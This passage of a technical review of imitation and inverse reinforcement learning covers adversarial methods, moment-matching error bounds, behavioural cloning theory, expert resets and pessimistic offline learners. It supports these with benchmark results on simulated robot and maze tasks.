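| Hopper | 1,078 | 1,006 | 13 | 445 | 1,193 |
| Walker2D | 1,107 | 220 | 281 | 322 | 645 |

Generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL) did best overall. Its reward for a state-action pair is the pair's average similarity to the expert's pairs minus its average similarity to the learner's, with similarity computed by a fixed formula. But the method compares every pair with every other, so it used over 10 gigabytes of memory, about ten times as much as the other methods.

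The comparison puts GAIL at a disadvantage because Arulkumaran and Lillrank used AIRL's reward formula for it and left out the episode-length correction. Their reinforcement learning algorithm was also weak on Walker2D, where it scored only 536 even with the true reward. Still, behavioral cloning beat both adversarial methods on three of the four robots.

GMMIL is also only loosely "non-adversarial". Its formula gives, up to scale, the reward with the largest value gap in a class of rewards built from the similarity measure. The reward player therefore still plays a best response, but finding it no longer requires training.

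Jain and colleagues do the same with learned features. Their reward weights point along μ_E − μ(π), the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's. Abbeel and Ng used nearly the same rule in 2004, but with a running mixture of policies instead of the latest policy.

The newer part is how the method estimates μ(π). A network learns successor features, the discounted totals of each feature that will follow a given state and action. Multiplying these totals by the weights immediately gives the value of each action, so the policy player needs no separate value network when the reward changes. A second network learns the features themselves, most successfully by predicting the next state.

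On ten simulated control tasks with one demonstration and no record of the expert's actions, the method's mean normalised return was 16% higher than its competitors'. It did almost as well with a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, while the adversarial baselines got considerably worse. When Jain and colleagues trained the features adversarially instead, they again needed a gradient penalty and a decaying learning rate. Exploration is still a problem because the policy player has to find the behaviour that earns the reward.

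### A new formula and a shorter step

Two methods from autumn 2025 keep a trained reward player and change how it acts. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, leave the classifier alone and replace the formula that turns its output into a reward. They had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, write and recombine candidate formulas, and scored each by training a policy with it on a miniature version of the game Space Invaders. After 200 candidates and three hours, the best was

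r(x) = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1)

where x = log D − log(1 − D). The result stays between 0 and 1. A pair with x = −2, which is typical of random behaviour, earns under 1% of what a pair with x = 0 earns, compared with 18% under GAIL's formula. Chirra and colleagues argue that GAIL's learner wastes effort on these small rewards for poor behaviour.

On Space Invaders, the new formula brought the learner 20% closer to the expert in Wasserstein distance and raised its normalised score by 12.5% over GAIL's. It also did better on most measures in games and robot tasks that were not used in the search. GAIL's formula did better in two of five regularisation settings for the classifier: no regularisation (0.85 to 0.80) and an entropy bonus (0.73 to 0.61). With the new formula, the game is no longer zero-sum, because the policy maximises a quantity that the classifier does not minimise. The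 method also has no convergence guarantee. The new reward is always positive. Chirra and colleagues attribute the poor scores of the mostly negative formulas in the miniature games to episodes ending early, so part of the new formula's lead over them probably comes from its sign.

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, limit how far the reward player can move. They start from the maximum likelihood version of the maximum entropy method. They choose each new reward to maximise the value gap against the current policy minus a constant C times the largest change in reward at any state-action pair. They prove that the likelihood of the demonstrations never falls, provided the policy player solves its problem exactly.

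Taken literally, though, the rule never changes the reward. Changing every reward by at most ε can raise the gap by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 200ε for γ = 0.99. With two actions, C is at least 40,000, so the penalty always outweighs the gain. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large. Their practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces it with an adjustable coefficient, so the guarantee no longer applies.

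The argument for PIRO therefore depends on its test results. The table gives average scores over five runs from a single demonstration. ML-IRL is an earlier likelihood method that lacks PIRO's limit on reward changes.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 997 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 508 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker2d | 5,525 | 4,158 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
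| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,536 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 1,299 | 11,873 | 12,587 |

ML-IRL had already achieved most of the improvement over GAIL, and PIRO adds another 1% to 18%. Each PIRO iteration took 96 to 178 seconds, compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL. On a harder task, turning a pen with a robot hand, PIRO scored 254, well ahead of the other methods but far below the expert's 1,063.

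### Learning a reward without a policy player

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) recovers a reward through a sequence of steps that each run once, with no game between a reward player and a policy player. The method first clones the expert with a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into an action in small steps. In doing so, the network learns how to change an action to make it more typical of the expert, which is the gradient of log π(a | s) with respect to the action. For a soft-optimal expert, log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/α. Because V doesn't depend on the action, this gradient equals the gradient of Q divided by α. After allowing for a chosen reference policy, the method fits Q to these gradients, computes V from Q, and subtracts the discounted value of the next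 state from Q to get the reward.

The slopes do not fully determine Q, because adding any function b(s) to Q leaves them unchanged. This addition changes the reward by b(s) − γb(s′), which is potential shaping again. The method chooses among these equally well-fitting rewards by preferring small ones and setting the value of finished states to zero. The choice appears useful, because results on all the tasks tested got worse without it.

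Across mazes, a simulated kitchen and two manipulation tasks, the method took 41% to 69% less time than the fastest alternative, including the time to train the diffusion policy. In the smallest maze, it took 0.43 hours, compared with 1.38 for AIRL. The rewards it learned had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true rewards, versus 0.69 for ML-IRL and 0.66 for AIRL.

Without a policy player, nothing tests the reward against behaviour the expert never showed. The slopes are most reliable near recorded actions, and performance fell when Chen and colleagues used half or a quarter of the demonstrations. The method also assumes that the expert is soft-optimal and requires recorded transitions from the reference policy as well as the demonstrations. It outputs a reward, so training a policy on it still requires reinforcement learning, which Chen and colleagues ran separately to test the maze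 and kitchen rewards.

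## Moment matching: what the game guarantees that copying does not

Behavioural cloning is simpler than any of these games and takes less computation, and in Arulkumaran and Lillrank's comparison it beat GAIL and AIRL on three of four robots. The theoretical reason to use the game anyway is what happens after the learner makes a mistake. Swamy and colleagues' *Of Moments and Matching* treats imitation as matching moments, the expected totals of certain functions along a trajectory. Cloning, GAIL and methods that query the expert during training all do this. But they compare the learner with the expert in different states, which affects how much a small error can reduce the total reward over an episode.

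### Three games

*A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) uses the example of a car learning to drive around a track. Cloning uses only recordings of an expert's laps, while GAIL also lets the car drive. An older method, DAgger, records the car's own laps, has the expert say what they would have done at each camera image, adds the answers to the training data and repeats.

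Each approach corresponds to a payoff. The 2021 paper treats f as a cost, so the signs here are reversed:

Reward game: U₁(π, f) = (1/T) · [ J(expert, f) − J(π, f) ]

Off-policy Q game: U₂(π, f) = (1/T) · E_expert Σ [ f(s_t, expert's action) − f(s_t, learner's action) ]

On-policy Q game: U₃(π, f) = (1/T) · E_learner Σ [ f(s_t, expert's action) − f(s_t, learner's action) ]

E_expert averages over the states the expert visits, and E_learner averages over those the learner visits. In U₁, f is a reward. In U₂ and U₃, f is a Q-function, the expected total reward after taking an action and then following a given policy. By the performance difference lemma, a standard result, the learner's total shortfall equals T·U₂ when f is the learner's Q-function and T·U₃ when f is the expert's.

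| Game | Runs the learner in the environment | Questions the expert | Examples | Bound on the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | yes | no | GAIL, maximum entropy method | O(εT) |
| Off-policy Q | no | no | behavioural cloning | O(εT²) |
| On-policy Q | yes | yes | DAgger | O(εHT) |

### Where the bounds come from

Suppose the learner has solved the reward game to accuracy ε, so that neither player can gain more than ε/2 by changing strategy alone. If the policy player switched to the expert's own policy, the payoff would be 0, so the current payoff is at most ε/2. The reward player can add at most another ε/2, so no reward in the class gives a payoff above ε. If the true reward r is in the class, then

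J(expert, r) − J(π, r) = T · U₁(π, r) ≤ T · max_f U₁(π, f) ≤ εT

The same steps work for the Q games, but the functions take larger values. If single rewards lie between 0 and 1, a Q-function can reach T, because it adds up the rewards for the rest of the episode. An error of ε on the scale of single rewards can therefore mean an error of εT in long-term value at each step, or εT² over the episode.

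In the on-policy game, a recoverability constant H, unrelated to the entropy H(π) of earlier sections, replaces one factor of T. H is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards, or roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover. The bound is as good as the reward game's when H is small and worsens to cloning's as H approaches T.

Swamy and colleagues use a cliff example to show that cloning's T² loss is sometimes unavoidable. A learner that steps off the cliff stays at the bottom, earning nothing, for the rest of the episode. Suppose it steps off with probability 0.1 at the first of 100 steps and otherwise acts perfectly. Its error averaged over the expert's states is only 0.001 per step, but it loses about 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is εT². In the reward game, the same learner has a payoff of about 0.1, because the reward player can penalise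 every step at the bottom. To reach an ε of 0.001 in the game, the learner would have to fall about a hundred times less often, so the game's better bound comes partly from a stricter definition of ε.

### Two drivers who make the same mistake

In their lecture notes, Swamy and colleagues use a small loop to show how errors compound. In a simplified version, a car is either in its lane or on the verge, and it earns a reward of 1 for each step in the lane. The expert never leaves the lane. Two learners start in the lane and leave it with probability 0.001 per step. One steers back at the next step, while the other stays on the verge until the episode ends.

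| Steps in the episode | Shortfall of the driver who steers back | Shortfall of the driver who stays on the verge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 4.8 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 18.6 |

Doubling the horizon doubles the first driver's shortfall, which is about εT. It nearly quadruples the second driver's, which is about half of εT².

Behavioural cloning can't distinguish between these drivers. The expert is never on the verge, so the recordings contain no example of what to do there. In the lane, both drivers give the expert's action a probability of 0.999, so their cloning losses are identical however many recordings there are. The off-policy Q game has the same problem, since U₂ is equal for the two drivers for every f.

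The reward player can distinguish the two drivers because it observes where each one goes. With a reward of 1 in the lane and 0 on the verge, the value gap over 100 steps is 0.10 for the first driver and 4.8 for the second. This gives the policy player an incentive to learn to steer back, even though nobody demonstrated it. Without learning this, the second driver could reduce its gap to 0.10 only by leaving the lane just once in 50,000 steps. DAgger can also correct the second driver, by asking the expert what to do on the verge.

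### What the linear bound leaves open

The bound assumes that the true reward is in the class, and the choice of class also affects which mistakes the learner tries to avoid. In another example from the lecture notes, two policies leave the expert's state equally often, but one changes lanes and the other crashes. If the class contains every bounded reward, the reward player can penalise the lane change as heavily as the crash. A class built from what matters to passengers would lead the learner to prefer the lane change to the crash.

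Recoverability still matters in the reward game. Swamy and colleagues prove that in some problems where the expert can't recover, choosing the wrong action with probability κ in any one state leads to a shortfall on the order of κT², even if the learner can question the expert. For the shortfall to grow only linearly in T, the learner has to make mistakes less often as episodes get longer.

The bound also takes ε as given, but to reach it the policy player may have to search exponentially many action sequences. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove that knowing the reward doesn't remove the difficulty. They construct problems with two-step episodes in which the learner knows the reward exactly and can question the expert. The number of rounds it needs still grows in proportion to the number of states, because it knows which states are rewarded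 but not which actions lead to them.

### The case for cloning

The quadratic bound holds ε fixed as episodes get longer. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) argues that under common assumptions ε shrinks instead, so cloning's performance gap grows only linearly with the horizon.

Their proof treats each episode as a whole. Suppose the expert is deterministic. If the learner never departs from the expert's actions during an episode, it does as well as the expert, and otherwise it loses at most T. The expected shortfall is therefore at most T times the probability of at least one departure. Until the first departure, the learner and the expert visit the same states, so this probability is the same on the expert's trajectories as on the learner's, despite covariate shift.

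Recordings limit this probability directly. A deterministic policy that departs from the expert in 1% of episodes has a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of matching 1,000 recorded episodes. Among 1,000 such policies, the chance that any of them matches every recording is below 5%. If the expert's policy is also a candidate, cloning therefore returns a policy with a shortfall of at most 0.01·T, with 95% confidence. This is consistent with the quadratic bound, εT². When one slip ruins an episode of 100 steps, a 1% chance of slipping per episode is about 0.0001 per step, so εT² is 1, the same as 0.01·T.

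For n recordings and a finite policy class Π, the general bound is

J(expert, r) − J(π, r) ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ, where R is the largest possible total reward. The theorem applies to cloning with the usual log loss, the negative log-probability of the expert's actions. Merely counting wrong actions also works if training is perfect, but a small optimisation error can then cost T times as much as it does with the log loss.

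The policy class Π has to contain the expert, and ln |Π| must not grow with the horizon T. The second condition is plausible when one network chooses the actions at every step, as in nearly all practical work. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, ln |Π| grows in proportion to T, the quadratic dependence on T returns, and querying the expert can help.

Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this result for every policy class. In a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, every algorithm has a shortfall of at least a constant times T/n for some reward and expert, even if it can query the expert and knows the transition rule. Experts that randomize their actions are harder to imitate. When the reward per step can be as high as 1, cloning may need on the order of T² recordings, but in the worst case so does any interactive method.

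In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the learner the same network architecture as the expert, so the learner's policy class contained the expert's policy. On a walking robot and an Atari game, with total reward rescaled to a fixed range, cloning's shortfall did not grow noticeably as the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps. It did grow in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order. They attribute the growth to the task, since longer sequences require a more complex policy.

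### When no available policy matches the expert

The lecture notes give three sources of ε: too few recordings, imperfect optimisation, and a policy class that doesn't contain the expert. More data reduces the first and more computing power reduces the second, but neither removes the third, known as misspecification. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human driver at a junction who understands hand gestures that the car's sensors can't recognise. A robot whose body differs from its teacher's has a similar problem.

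The two drivers on the loop are a misspecified example because the class contains no policy that never leaves the lane. If it contained one, log-loss cloning would choose it. With only the two imperfect drivers, cloning has no basis for choosing between them, whereas the reward game picks the one who steers back. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that misspecification can bring back the extra factor of T. This happens when the best available policy is close to the expert only step by step, but not when it is close over whole trajectories in a stronger sense.

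Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that a learner can avoid the extra factor. Their procedure picks the policy whose occupancy measure is closest to the expert's, where distance is measured by the bounded test function that separates the two most. This is a version of the reward game. The chosen policy's shortfall is at most 3/(1 − γ) times the smallest distance any available policy can achieve, plus a sampling error. Since 1/(1 − γ) is the discounted counterpart of T, the bound is linear in the horizon. The procedure assumes a known transition rule and ignores computing time, so the theorem shows what a learner can achieve from the data but doesn't provide a practical method.

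*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) measured a strong dependence on the horizon for cloning and a weaker one for DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence in similar tasks where the class contained the expert, so the 2025 paper suggests that misspecification may matter more than sampling error.

Viano and colleagues tested this by shrinking the learner. Their experts were networks with two layers of 64 neurons, and the learners had between 2 and 64 neurons per layer. At full size, cloning and DAgger did well in all four environments, but both got worse as the learner shrank. A new method, OVI, still did well at the smallest size.

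OVI turns the on-policy Q game into an algorithm. It learns a separate policy for each step t, in order:

1. Run the policies already learned for earlier steps, and ask the expert for an action in each state reached at step t.
2. Choose the Q-function under which the expert's answers most outscore the learner's choices, then make the actions it scores highly more likely. Repeat this for many rounds.
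3. Average the policies from these rounds, and keep the result for step t.

The earlier policies no longer change, so the states at step t stay fixed while the two players adapt. (The experiments used an approximation with one policy for all steps.) The guarantee requires the class to contain the expert's Q-function, but not the expert's policy. This is often easier to satisfy. For example, an expert may choose among equally good actions in a complicated way, and a learner that only needs to match the expert's value does not have to reproduce that pattern.

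OVI has this advantage only because it can query the expert. Viano and colleagues construct two-step problems in which a set of two candidate Q-functions includes the right one, yet any method that uses only recordings needs a number of recordings proportional to the number of states. Inverse reinforcement learning normally can't query the expert, so OVI's results support the on-policy Q game more directly than the reward game. OVI also needs many queries. Its basic guarantee requires 16 times as many to halve the shortfall, though a variant reduces this to four times as many.

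### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' proof depends on the learner choosing exactly the expert's action. When the action is a steering angle, the learner will almost always be off by a fraction of a degree, so it departs from the expert in nearly every episode and the bound becomes useless. For this reason, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes results of this kind as ill-suited to continuous control.

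Errors can compound much faster when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that cloning's error can grow exponentially with the horizon even in a stable system, because an imperfect policy and the system's response can amplify each other's errors. The proof covers the worst case, and Foster and colleagues saw no such growth in their walking robot, which also had continuous actions. More complex policies or recordings that cover more situations may avoid the problem. It is still an open question how much interacting with the environment helps.

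### One demonstration and a thousand steps

Neither bound explains why adversarial imitation sometimes succeeds with a single demonstration. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared cloning with a reward game that allowed any reward between −1 and 1, using the one-legged robot Hopper. Over 1,000 steps, cloning's shortfall was 2,543 and the game's was 33. Over 100 steps, cloning did slightly better, with a shortfall of 3 against the game's 16.

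The explanation applies to problems in which any wrong action leads permanently to a bad state, much as Hopper's robot falls over. For example, an episode might last two steps and be equally likely to start in either of two good states, A and B. The expert earns 1 per step. There are two recordings of the expert, both starting in A, and one moves to B at the second step. Neither shows what the expert does in B at the first step, so the cloner picks one of two actions there at random. It therefore starts in B and picks the wrong action in a quarter of episodes, losing both rewards each time, so its average shortfall is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

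The reward game leads the learner to the right action in B at the first step, even though the recordings don't show it. A wrong action there puts the learner in the bad state at the second step, where the expert never is, and the reward player can penalise that difference. In this class of problems, the same reasoning determines every action except the last, which has no later step after it. The shortfall is therefore at most about 1, however long the episode is.

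In a test with 20 states and one demonstration, the game's shortfall was 0.71 for both 1,000 and 2,000 steps, while cloning's was 999 and 1,999. However, the cloner learned a separate policy for each step, which is the case Foster and colleagues exclude. A cloner with one policy for all steps could have learned the expert's action from every step of the demonstration, since that action was the same in all the good states. This objection doesn't explain the result on Hopper, where the states and actions are continuous.

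Xu and colleagues also give a class of problems in which the game has no such advantage. If the learner can never leave its starting state, later steps give no information about earlier actions, and the game's worst-case shortfall grows linearly with the horizon. Their analysis assumes a deterministic expert and a known transition rule. Even in the favourable problems, cloning has the better bound once there are more than about |S|·T⁴ recordings, where |S| is the number of states. For 20 states and 1,000 steps, that is 20 trillion recordings, and a small change to the game removes cloning's advantage even there.

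### A small reward class or a simple policy

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour favour inverse reinforcement learning when the reward is simple and cloning when the policy is simple. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* reaches a similar conclusion for policy classes that contain the expert, but adds that the source of the randomness matters. When the expert is random and the total reward is between 0 and 1, both methods need a number of demonstrations that grows as one over the square of the permitted shortfall. For the game, this number is also proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, and for cloning, to the logarithm of the number of candidate policies.

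Cloning does better when the expert is deterministic but the environment is random. It only has to learn which action the expert takes in each state, while the game also has to estimate how often the expert visits each state, which depends partly on luck. Suppose there are 10 candidate rewards and a million candidate policies, and the variance of the expert's total reward is 0.25. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the guarantees give:

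| Permitted shortfall | Demonstrations for the game | Demonstrations for cloning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58 | 138 |
| 0.01 | 5,756 | 1,382 |

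## Expert resets: reducing the cost of the policy player's step

These figures leave out the work of collecting the learner's own trajectories, which is where Swamy and colleagues' 2023 paper starts. Imitating an expert should be fairly easy, because the expert has already found good behaviour. But the game turns imitation into reinforcement learning, so the learner has to search for good behaviour itself, and repeat the search for each new reward.

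### One reward among a million paths

Swamy and colleagues use a tree to show how long the search can take. The agent picks one of |A| actions at each of T steps, and every sequence of actions leads to a different endpoint, so there are |A|^T endpoints. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. Each reward function in the class gives a reward of 1 at a single endpoint and 0 everywhere else. The learner can't tell whether it is on the right path until it reaches the end, so in the worst case it has to try every path. With two actions, there are about a million paths for 20 steps and about 10³⁰ for 100 steps.

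The resulting theorem shows that, on some problems, the dual and primal schedules each need on the order of |A|^T interactions to bring the learner's shortfall below half of the best achievable value. In the dual schedule, the learner searches the tree afresh for each reward. In the primal schedule, it trains on the average of past rewards, so several endpoints may give some reward, but the amounts can differ and the learner still has to check them all.

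The theorem applies to these algorithms, not to imitation in general. A single demonstration contains the right action at every point on the expert's path, so cloning solves the tree without interaction. The standard game is slow because only the reward player uses the demonstrations.

### Restarting the learner in the expert's states

The remedy in the 2023 paper is to start the learner's practice runs in states from the recordings, much as a list of waypoints would help someone solve a maze. The first algorithm, Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP), learns a separate policy for each step, working backwards from the last. For step t, it does the following:

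1. Put the learner in a state that the expert visited at step t.
2. Take a random action, then follow the policies already learned for the later steps until the episode ends.
3. After many such runs, solve a small game over the choice at step t. The reward player picks the reward under which the expert's action most outscores the learner's, counting everything up to the end of the episode.

In the tree, the learner starts one step from the expert's endpoint and tries both branches. It then starts two steps away, already knowing the last move. Twenty steps take about 40 trials instead of a million. In general, the number of interactions grows as T⁴|A|²/ε², multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidate policies and rewards, where ε is the error allowed in each small game. For 100 steps, two actions and ε = 0.1, that is about 40 billion interactions before constants and the logarithm,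 which is still a lot but far fewer than 10³⁰.

Training a separate policy for each step is a burden in long episodes, so the second algorithm, No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM), trains a single policy. In each run it picks a step at random, resets the learner to a state the expert visited at that step, takes a random action and then follows the current policy. The reward collected from there on estimates how good the action was. NRMM fits the next policy to the estimates from all rounds so far, which makes the policy player no-regret. One round takes on the order of T³|A|²/ε² interactions, again times a logarithm, and the average regret typically falls as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

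The reward player in NRMM still compares complete trajectories. It could compare only the parts after each restart, but the estimates would be noisier. If rewards at different steps vary independently, the variance would be about 50 times higher for 100-step episodes.

### What the rollouts add to cloning

Both algorithms can fall short of the expert by as much as εT², where ε is now the average training error. Swamy and colleagues prove with the earlier cliff example that this bound is tight. The learner practises from states the expert reached, but in a real episode its own mistakes may take it to other states. Viano and colleagues' OVI avoids this mismatch by working forwards through the learner's own states, but it has to query the expert in those states.

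Cloning has the same quadratic bound and requires no interaction, so restarts are only worthwhile if they have some other advantage. The 2023 paper illustrates one with a grid of three rows. At each step, the agent moves up, moves down or stays in its row, and it earns a reward of 1 in the top two rows. The expert always stays in the middle row. Suppose the episode has 100 steps, and the learner's policy for the second step moves down with probability 0.1, while its later policies never change rows. The learner has yet to choose its policy for the first step.

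A cloner copies the expert and stays in the centre. One time in ten, the next move takes it to the bottom row, where it stays for the rest of the episode, so it loses about 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 on average. MMDP tries each first move and then follows the flawed later policies to the end of the episode. Moving up earns more because a slip from the top row leads only to the centre, and the learner's shortfall is then zero.

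This result depends on a narrow reward class. If the reward player could reward only the centre row, it would penalise a learner that moved up, and MMDP would stay in the centre, as the cloner does.

### FILTER

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, has an error linear in T but may need an exponential search. FILTER (Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets) combines the two methods by starting each run in an expert state with probability α and in an ordinary start state otherwise. Setting α = 1 gives NRMM, and α = 0 gives roughly the standard method. The shortfall is at most the smaller of two bounds, one quadratic in T that depends on the error from expert states, and one linear in T that depends on the error from ordinary starts. However, training on a mixture doesn't guarantee that either error is small, and Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not prove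 a stronger guarantee.

The experiments tested FILTER on three simulated walking or running robots, each with 25 demonstrations, and on two large mazes that a four-legged "ant" had to cross. On the robots, the simulator sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one, because without this noise cloning matched the expert. The baselines were cloning and a much improved version of GAIL. Over ten runs, FILTER found good policies considerably faster than the improved GAIL on four of the five tasks. Starting equally often from expert states and from the usual initial states worked best for the robots. Starting only from expert states worked best in the mazes, where exploration is harder. The experiments did not include MMDP, since the episodes could last 1,000 steps.

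### Competing with the expert

Restarts fit easily into the primal schedule, and the published version of the 2023 paper proves that they also work in the dual schedule, because the policy player only has to score about as well as the expert. An early draft had concluded that they would not work there. The apparent problem was that the dual schedule's policy player is supposed to find the best response to each interim reward. The expert may be far from optimal under that reward, so practising in the expert's states might never lead to the best response.

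If the reward in the two-route game is entirely on the bridge, the best response is to take the bridge every day, for a value of 1. The commuter's value is 0.7, so a learner needs to take the bridge on only 70% of days to match the commuter.

Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, weaken the requirement further, so that the learner has to keep up with the expert only on average over the rounds. Write U(π, f) for the value gap, as before, and suppose that

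(1/N) Σ U(π_i, f_i) ≤ ε_E

If the reward player's average regret is ε_f, then every reward f in the class satisfies

(1/N) Σ U(π_i, f) ≤ (1/N) Σ U(π_i, f_i) + ε_f ≤ ε_E + ε_f

The left side is the gap of the mixture of all the policies, so the mixture's shortfall under the true reward is at most ε_E + ε_f. The earlier proof for two no-regret players assumed that the policy player competes with every policy, but its last step compared the learner only with the expert.

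Under the weaker requirement, the learner may no longer improve on a poor expert. Syed and Schapire's learner could do so because it gave best responses, but a learner that only has to match an operator who never repairs the machine may never repair it either. The final reward may also fail to explain the expert's behavior. For example, a learner that always splits its crossings 70/30 matches the commuter under every reward, so the reward player could leave all the weight on the bridge forever without regret, even though always taking the bridge beats the commuter under that reward.

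### Expert data in the learner's updates

Restarts need a simulator that can begin in any state. Wu and colleagues give the example of a robot learning a backflip, where nobody can start the robot in mid-air. One alternative is to use the recordings during training. A more drastic one is Chen and colleagues' loop-free method, which removes the policy player's step altogether.

Ren and colleagues' first method, HyPE, starts every episode normally but trains the learner's value estimates on a mix of its own data and the expert's, so the learner sees transitions that lead to high reward before it can produce them. HyPE needs neither restarts nor a model of the environment, but its efficiency guarantee requires technical conditions on the environment and the value network that are hard to check in practice.

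The second method, HyPER, fits a model of the environment to the same mixture of data and trains the policy inside it. A learned model can start in any state, so HyPER can use restarts without a special simulator. HyPER assumes the environment is predictable enough to model, and the bound on the learner's shortfall includes a model-error term that grows as T².

On simulated robots with 64 demonstrations and occasional random actions, HyPE and HyPER reached the highest rewards. HyPER had 150,000 interactions, while the model-free methods had a million. In a large ant maze, every earlier interactive method, including FILTER, scored zero. HyPE made some progress but beat behavioral cloning only when Ren and colleagues added resets. HyPER did so without needing resets in the real environment.

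FILTER scored zero despite its earlier success in such mazes. Ren and colleagues explain that the strongest 2023 maze results also used expert data in the policy updates. According to the 2023 appendix, those runs began with 10,000 steps of behavioral cloning. The 2023 paper's improved GAIL baseline had both advantages too, so restarts may still have contributed to FILTER's results, but they were not enough alone.

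*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned model to make only local corrections to a cloned policy's plans. The cloned policy proposes a robot arm's next eight actions. A planner tries small changes to this plan inside the model, scores them with a reward trained on the value gap, and carries out the first action of the best plan before planning again. On 12 simulated manipulation tasks, this beat the cloned policy at every dataset size. In further tests, cloning levelled off after 100 demonstrations and still did worse with 200, about ten times as many as the planner had. Updating the policy directly by reinforcement learning also did worse, even with five times as much interaction. The planner needs a starting policy good enough for small corrections to help, and it needs extra computation at every decision.

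### Pessimism about unfamiliar actions

Adding expert data doesn't always stop needless exploration. In the tree, a learner may have data showing that the leftmost path gives a reward and still try all the others, because it has no data showing that they don't. Wu and colleagues borrow a remedy from offline reinforcement learning. Because offline methods learn from a fixed dataset, they need to handle actions outside it cautiously, and many do so by giving those actions a low estimated value. In the tree, the recordings contain no right turns, so the learner gives right turns a low value and goes left without checking a million endpoints.

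Their method runs an offline algorithm as the policy player's step but continues to collect new trajectories. The reward player trains on these, and the learner uses them to learn how to recover from small mistakes. The table gives the average number of rounds that each version took to reach 90% of the expert's score and stay there for five rounds. All versions trained on expert data. The first, soft actor-critic, had no pessimism.

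| Policy player's algorithm | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| CQL | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| IQL | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

The offline algorithms were faster in 14 of 16 cases, though each case averages only three or four runs. In a small ant maze, the version with CQL reached 97% of the expert's performance, compared with 74% for cloning and 21% for soft actor-critic. On HalfCheetah with 1% random actions, CQL and soft actor-critic both matched the expert, while cloning reached 78%. CQL's pessimism therefore changed the final result mainly where exploration was hard.

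Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Conservatism* that a pessimistic learner that must also model its environment avoids unfamiliar states, so it never collects the data that would make them familiar. If a disturbance then pushes it into such a state, its model is of little help. Their method, RECON, adds a second policy that explores during training, looking for states where the model is uncertain but from which the main policy seems able to return to expert-like behaviour. The exploring policy controls 150 steps of a 500-step episode.

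The table compares RECON with CMIL, a pessimistic method that has the same main policy but no explorer. Results are averaged over three runs and given as total reward for the first two tasks and success rate as a percentage for the others.

| Task | CMIL | RECON | CMIL, delayed actions | RECON, delayed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 906 | 909 | 409 | 596 |
| Walker | 421 | 594 | 133 | 185 |
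| Drawer | 100 | 100 | 95 | 97 |
| Faucet | 30 | 70 | 5 | 85 |
| Handle | 75 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Hammer | 0 | 3 | 8 | 26 |
| U-Maze | 40 | 45 | 37 | 44 |
| PointMaze | 41 | 100 | 30 | 100 |

RECON's advantage is large on Walker, Faucet and PointMaze and small or absent elsewhere under normal conditions. Its Faucet score was higher with delayed actions than without, which suggests that results from three runs are very noisy.

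### When the learner can't follow the expert

Staying near the expert makes sense only if the learner can behave like the expert. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to get there. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a theorem that some problems require exponentially many interactions when the policy class doesn't contain the expert, even if the learner can query the expert's long-term value for any action. Expert resets therefore need a further condition to make learning efficient.

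Their condition concerns how much the learner can improve its current policy, measured in the expert's states. Let ε_Π be the largest amount, over all rewards and policies in the two classes, by which the best improvement within the learner's class falls short of the best improvement by any actions. With unlimited demonstrations, the shortfall of their algorithm, GUITAR, is then at most

T·ε_Π + T²·ε + T·√(ln |F| / n)

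where ε is the error in the policy player's step, |F| is the number of candidate rewards and n is the number of rounds. More computation reduces the last two terms but not the first. The first grows only linearly with T if ε_Π stays bounded as episodes get longer. On a cliff, where no policy can recover from a mistake, the condition doesn't capture the difficulty.

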